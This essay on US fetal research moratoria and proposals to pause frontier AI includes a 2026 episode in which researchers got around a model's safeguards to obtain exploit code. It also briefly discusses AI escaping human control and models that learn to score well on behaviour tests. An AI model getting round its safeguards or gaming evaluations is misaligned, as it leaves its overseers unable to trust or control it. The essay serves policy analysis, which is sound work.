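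The requirement stayed in place after the Board was gone. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Biomedical Ethics in U.S. Public Policy* (1993), written for Congress, found that the regulations still provided for a Board and that an attempt to revive it had stalled in 1988. Meanwhile, IVF became an ordinary treatment in private clinics. Boonstra points out that private research flourished without the federal oversight and ethical review that come with public money. The Board had foreseen this in 1979, when it argued that federal involvement could settle questions about risk to mothers and children and influence how clinics used the procedure. Stopping funding was a poor way to get the technology examined, because it removed the government from the examination and left the clinics free to continue.

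Congress ended the requirement in the NIH Revitalization Act of 1993, nearly 18 years after HEW had imposed it. But in 1995 Congress barred federal funding for research in which human embryos are destroyed, discarded or knowingly exposed to serious risk, which again ruled out most IVF research. This time, at least, legislators had made the decision openly.

In 1985 Congress imposed another pause, suspending for three years the waivers that allowed fetal research to exceed minimal risk. It also created a Biomedical Ethics Advisory Committee, overseen by a board of members of Congress. Congress took almost a year to appoint the board, and the board took nearly two and a half more years to assemble the committee. The committee first met in September 1988, a week before it was due to expire. Congress extended both the committee and the pause, which would now last until the committee reported.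 In 1989 the committee collapsed because of political disagreement on the board, before it had issued any reports.

### The fetal tissue moratorium of 1988

The next dispute was about tissue from dead fetuses. For decades, scientists had used such tissue to grow cells in the laboratory with little controversy, and that work led to the polio vaccine. In the 1980s, surgeons began transplanting fetal brain cells into people with Parkinson's disease, whose own cells no longer make enough dopamine.

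*Abortion Politics, Science, and Research Ethics* (Fletcher, 1992) describes how this led to a ban. John Fletcher (not the Joseph Fletcher who wrote for the Commission) ran the bioethics programme at NIH's hospital until 1987 and opposed the moratorium. In 1986, NIH neurosurgeons designed a study offering patients fetal cell transplants. An internal panel approved it in September 1987, but NIH's director expected controversy and asked his superiors at HHS to review it. In March 1988, Robert Windom, the Assistant Secretary for Health, withheld approval from the study and from all similar research that used tissue from induced abortions. Under the rules, the question would have gone to the Ethics Advisory Board, but no board existed, so Windom told NIH to convene a special panel and gave it ten questions.

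The panel voted 18 to 3 in December 1988 that federal funding was acceptable public policy, provided that researchers followed twelve guidelines, which included keeping a woman's decision to have an abortion separate from any decision to donate tissue. NIH's standing advisory committee endorsed the report unanimously. Windom left office that month without acting on it. On 2 November 1989 the new Secretary, Louis Sullivan, extended the moratorium indefinitely, on the ground that the administration and Congress opposed funding anything that would "encourage or promote abortion". He added that private sponsors could continue the research.

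Officials chose the word "indefinitely" for legal reasons. A permanent ban would have required formal rulemaking, with public comment and a good chance of a lawsuit, and the department's lawyer had warned that even the extension was legally doubtful. In July 1991 the House of Representatives passed a bill to overturn the moratorium, but the vote was 16 short of the number needed to override a veto. President Bill Clinton lifted the moratorium in January 1993, shortly after taking office and almost five years after it began. Later that year Congress passed a law that allowed funding for such transplants, set conditions on consent, and banned the sale of tissue.

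A favourable review had ended the first pause in 1975 but did not end this one, partly because the two were drafted differently. Section 213 lapsed when the Commission made its recommendations, so that pause could end without HEW's agreement. Windom's moratorium had no such clause. His panel could only advise, and the decision stayed with officials in an administration that opposed abortion.

HEW also lifted its own moratorium in 1975, though it could have kept it, as Sullivan kept his. HEW had spent two years writing rules under which it intended to fund the research, and the Act required the Secretary to publish his reasons if he rejected the Commission's advice. Sullivan had no comparable duty or wish to proceed. His objection was also harder for a panel to resolve. The Commission had been asked how researchers should treat a living fetus, and could answer by limiting what they did. Sullivan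 objected to any link between federal money and abortion, which the panel's safeguards could weaken but not remove.

### Federal policy in 2026

Since then, policy on fetal tissue has largely followed the presidency. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *NIH Prohibits Use of Federal Funds for Research Involving Human Fetal Tissue* (2026) sets out the changes. In June 2019 the first Trump administration stopped HHS's own scientists from using tissue from induced abortions and required an Ethics Advisory Board to review outside proposals. The board met in 2020 and advised against funding 13 of the 14 proposals it reviewed. Compulsory review had also held up research in the 1980s, when IVF studies stopped because there was no board to review them. The Biden administration dropped the review requirement in April 2021 and said it would not convene another board.

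The present rule dates from 22 January 2026, when NIH (2026) announced that its funds may no longer support research on human fetal tissue from elective abortions, either in its own laboratories or elsewhere. Researchers may still use tissue from miscarriages and stillbirths, and those with existing grants may move the money to other work within the same project. The next day HHS extended the ban to everything it funds. Ertelt (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Bans Using Aborted Baby Parts in War Department Research*, an article for the anti-abortion site LifeNews, that the Department of War issued its own ban on 20 October, which is due to expire in October 2028. NIH did not announce an end date for its ban or a review that would lift it.

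Supporters make a moral argument close to the one Monsignor McHugh made to the Senate in 1974, that a government which pays for such research approves of it. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, called the use of this tissue "morally abhorrent" to many people, including himself. Supporters also argue that researchers now have alternatives, such as organoids (small clusters of cells grown to resemble an organ) and computer models. NIH adds that it funded only 77 projects with fetal tissue in fiscal year 2024, after a steady decline since 2019.

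That decline is weak evidence that scientists no longer need the tissue, because 2019 is also the year the government began to restrict it. But the numbers kept falling after the Biden administration lifted the restrictions, so better alternatives may be part of the cause. The moral argument does not depend on these numbers.

Critics say the alternatives are not good enough. The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR) supports more investment in them but says some questions still cannot be answered without fetal tissue. It also objects that NIH acted without consulting scientists. The policy exempts tissue from miscarriages, but Scientific American reports that such tissue does not work well for research. Participants at the National Academies' conference had made the same point in 1994, when tissue banks limited to miscarriages often found their material abnormal or infected.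 One researcher told Scientific American that there were no great alternative sources of money, which casts doubt on Sullivan's earlier assurance that private sponsors would fill the gap.

NIH has also paused approval of new human embryonic stem cell lines for use in the research it funds, while it studies whether other methods could replace these cells. The cells come from early embryos and can develop into almost any tissue. NIH asked for public comments by 24 April 2026, but its announcement set no date for finishing the review.

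## Could frontier AI be paused until it is reviewed? Proposals and arguments, 2022 to 2026

Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time, so the models that count as frontier change whenever a better one appears, as the Center for American Progress points out in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the leading developers, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek are also building frontier models. Anyone who proposes a pause has to decide what work must stop and what would allow it to start again.

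### Precedents for restraint

The research pause that AI researchers know best is one that biologists imposed on themselves. In July 1974, the month section 213 became law, Paul Berg and other scientists asked colleagues worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until the hazards had been better assessed or ways had been found to contain them. In February 1975, about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to its risk. NIH issued guidelines the following year. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from technology, held an AI conference at the same place in 2017 and named its conclusions the Asilomar AI Principles.

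The biologists worried mainly about accidents, so their pause resembles the AI proposals more than the fetal research moratorium does. But no law required them to pause, and many of those who decided when to resume wanted to do the experiments. Congress, by contrast, gave the question of fetal research to a body on which researchers were a minority.

In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas discusses technologies that people delayed or gave up. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. In England, inventors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. (The essay does not mention the 1974 moratorium, but the Commission similarly thought that researchers had read section 213 too broadly and stopped work that it allowed.) Maas argues that such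 cases are easy to miss because a technology that nobody built leaves little trace. Restraint was easier when a technology took a long time to build and earned nothing until it was finished, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. Maas finds these conditions weaker or absent in AI.

The principles in the Belmont Report have had a more direct influence on AI. In 2019 Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls condensed several sets of AI principles into five, four of which they took from medical ethics: beneficence, avoiding harm, autonomy and justice. Tom Beauchamp, who revised the Belmont Report, had co-written the textbook that made those four standard. They can guide people in building and using AI well, but they don't include a test for when to stop.

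### What would end each pause

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. They wanted developers and outside experts to spend the time writing shared safety protocols, but they named no body to decide whether the protocols were good enough.

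The institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025 had a narrower target and a more demanding condition. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

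A month later, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted a treaty to put such a ban into effect. The institute thinks superintelligence built with present methods is likely to cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which the researchers think could take decades. Two of them, Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, had argued earlier that year that governments should first build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop AI development, and then use it to halt development internationally.

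| Pause | What stops | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Section 213, 1974 | HEW's support for certain research on living fetuses | The Commission makes recommendations, whatever they are |
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months pass |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
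| Draft treaty, 2025 | Very large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Developers can build superintelligence safely |

A fixed time limit is the easiest way to end a pause, but it can expire before anything is settled. If developers had followed the 2023 letter, they could have resumed training after six months with no protocols and no agreement on what they were looking for.

Under Section 213, the ban would end once a report was delivered, whatever it concluded, so somebody at least had to examine the question first. But a pause of this kind can continue indefinitely if the report never arrives, as happened with Congress's second pause on fetal research when its committee collapsed.

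Requiring a finding of safety keeps a pause from ending merely because a committee has finished its work. But the pause might never end, because scientists may never agree or may have no way of showing that a system is safe. The 2025 statement also doesn't specify how many scientists can dissent before there is no consensus. The Commission approved its most disputed recommendations by 8 votes to 1, and it is unclear whether a similar split among AI scientists would count as consensus. The draft treaty is more definite, since it creates a council to govern the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first.

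Supporters of these proposals accept a very long pause because they think ending it too soon would be worse. If HEW had allowed fetal research too soon, it could have stopped funding it again, but nobody could reverse a decision to build an AI system that then escaped human control. That is a good reason to ask for more than a report, but it also increases the need to specify who will judge safety and by what test. A legislature could also combine the two approaches by setting a date for the report and keeping the ban in force for a fixed time afterwards while it votes.

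### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

The US government has already forced frontier models off the market once. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also released Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected organisations for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon then got around Fable's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

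On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the licence requirement as the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

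Anthropic tested weaker models, including some of its own older ones, and reports that all of them could produce the same exploit. It still trained a new classifier, an automated filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also blocks harmless requests more often than before. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and the public regained access the next day.

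| | Fetal research, 1974–75 | Fable and Mythos, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | An Act of Congress | A confidential letter under existing export rules |
| Scope | Research that HEW conducted or funded | Foreign nationals' access to two models, and in practice everyone's |
| Reviewer | An eleven-member Commission, with public meetings | The Commerce Department, working with Anthropic |
| Published criteria | The Act listed the questions for review but set no test for lifting the ban | None |
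| What ended it | The Commission's recommendations, after 313 days | The department's decision, after 18 days |

The legal basis was weak. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department cited a rule on military-intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but applied it to nearly all foreigners. The rules also count giving technology to a foreigner as an export only if someone "releases" it, and Fable's users never see its code or its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The department could reply that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, but the controls ended a week later.

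The conditions for ending the withdrawal were also unclear. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, an official first said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick instead said his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as GovCon Wire reported. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that no other agencies had formally reviewed the order and that none had to, according to S&P Global (2026). Government researchers did test the safeguards, and Anthropic reports that the researchers found them extremely strong.

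The order resembles the fetal tissue moratorium of 1988 more than section 213, because officials imposed it on their own authority and could keep it for as long as they liked. It ended quickly because the review dealt with one narrow problem that Anthropic could fix and both sides wanted a settlement. Bove (2026) notes in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The order stopped only the use of two finished models, so Anthropic could keep training new ones.

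The government has since kept its approach to reviewing models secret. An executive order of 2 June had called for a "voluntary framework" for examining new models and disclaimed any intention to require licences. The administration reportedly finished the framework in August but did not publish it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by Protect Democracy to obtain information about it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that even which models the framework covered was unknown. Conner's Center for American Progress article argues that Congress may need to give the president a clear power to restrict models temporarily, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a vote of Congress to overturn the restriction. Such a power would bring a future withdrawal closer to the 1974 arrangement.

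### How far the comparison holds

Section 213 worked by withholding federal money. Frontier developers get most of their money from investors and customers, so a ban on federal grants would barely slow them. It could also repeat what happened with IVF, which grew in private clinics while the lack of an Ethics Advisory Board blocked federal funding and oversight. A pause on AI would therefore have to restrict private companies directly.

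The June withdrawal shows that the government can act within hours, but Just Security argues that a compulsory licensing system would need a basis in statute. Scher and colleagues propose controlling the hardware, since frontier training needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Their treaty would forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. These measures are workable substitutes for control over grants, but they are much harsher. Part of the appeal of the 1974 ban was that, unlike Roncallo's bill, it punished nobody.

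#### Foreign competition

HEW could stop American money from paying for experiments in Helsinki, which was enough for people who objected to their government's involvement, even if the Finns continued. But an AI pause meant to prevent a catastrophe fails if another country causes it. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

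Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use game theory to ask when two rival states would each gain by pausing. In their model, each state chooses to pause, which is completely safe, or to race, which carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. The choice depends on four quantities:

- how far ahead one state is;
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (none) to 1 (winner takes all);
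- the cost of losing control of the AI, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1;
- how uncertain the states are about what it would take to build superintelligence.

A simpler case than the paper's shows the trade-off. Suppose that a state is sure to win if it races, and that its rival will win safely if it pauses. If winning is worth 1, racing is worth 0.85 minus 0.15 times the harm from losing control. If the winner takes all, pausing is worth nothing, so the state should pause only if that harm is more than about 5.7 times the value of winning. If the winner's advantage is 0.7, losing safely is worth 0.3 and the threshold falls to about 3.7.

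In the full model, both states pause when they expect racing to do enough harm. When they expect somewhat less harm, each prefers a joint pause but fears that the other will cheat, so the outcome depends on trust. In other conditions, the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. Both race when they are nearly level and fear defeat more than catastrophe.

The model is evidence against the claim that racing is always the rational choice, but it gives less support to the idea that governments would choose to pause now. Roussel and colleagues concede that the conditions for a moratorium currently look limited, and if China is only six months behind, the two countries may be close to the point where the model most favours racing. They argue that fear of losing control is growing, which would make a pause more likely, but neither government necessarily shares that fear. Two of the paper's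 seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement.

#### Deciding what to pause

Section 213 concerned a physical subject and a medical event, although Congress left "living" and "fetus" undefined. AI has no equally clear boundary. The draft treaty bases its limits on the amount of computation in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. It would ban runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the upper limit, so the treaty would ban training new models on the scale of one already in use.

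Computation is easy to measure in advance, but Tech Policy Press calls it "a screen, not a definition of risk". Developers can keep a training run just under the limit, find more efficient methods, or improve a finished model with relatively little further training. Scher and colleagues would restrict some research for this reason. A rough limit is more tolerable in a ten-month pause than in one lasting decades, because methods have less time to improve.

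#### What a review could settle

The Commission's hardest questions were ethical, and its members could answer them by arguing and voting. They also faced disputed facts, such as whether a fetus feels pain, and made recommendations without resolving that one. An AI commission would face ethical questions too, including how much risk to impose on people who never agreed to it, and it could probably report on those within months. But it could not establish by voting whether an AI system will resist human control, and it would need much better evidence to certify a system as safe.

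A pause might also stop the research that would supply this evidence. The Commission could rely on experiments from before the ban, including those in the Battelle study. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak to show the behaviour that worries researchers. He considers current models an excellent source of evidence. This weakens the objection, since researchers could still study existing models during a ban on training stronger ones. They could still be misled about the next generation, much as doctors who relied on monkey studies would have been wrong about whether the rubella vaccine could cross the human placenta.

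Reviewers cannot yet measure the risk well, even with access to today's models. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Developers report scores on tests of good behaviour, but a model may have learned in training to do well on those tests.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran into this problem when it examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment, meaning its models' pursuit of goals their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed with the claim as their best guess, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They described their review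 as "relatively lightweight" because they had worked only from the company's internal risk report. Anthropic removed nothing from the review, but it could have vetoed publication, a power HEW did not have over the Commission.

Access soon improved. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic supplied extensive private data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR again judged the catastrophic risk low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

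On this evidence, the condition for ending an AI pause could determine how long it lasts. A commission required only to report could finish within a year, and might well conclude that nobody knows how to measure the risk. The pause would then end under section 213's rule but continue, perhaps for decades, under the 2025 statement. Supporters of a halt think it should continue in that case, because they see ignorance of the risk as the main reason to stop.

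### The case against pausing

Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause altogether, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and developers can build it safely. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this. The benefits are personal to Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that is right, even a short delay would lead to many avoidable deaths.

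Amodei proposes slowing development instead. Companies would give outside evaluators employee-level access, democratic governments would help companies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the United States would seek coordination with China. Developers would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and the evaluators would confirm that they had. If developers had to wait for that confirmation before proceeding, the result would be a series of short pauses until review. Whether these pauses protected anyone would depend on the same immature methods of measuring risk.

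Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic, Amodei's company, is winning the race it proposes to slow. Amodei does want legislation, and Anthropic has begun admitting evaluators without waiting for it. But a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can set the terms, as Anthropic did when it kept the right to veto METR's October review.
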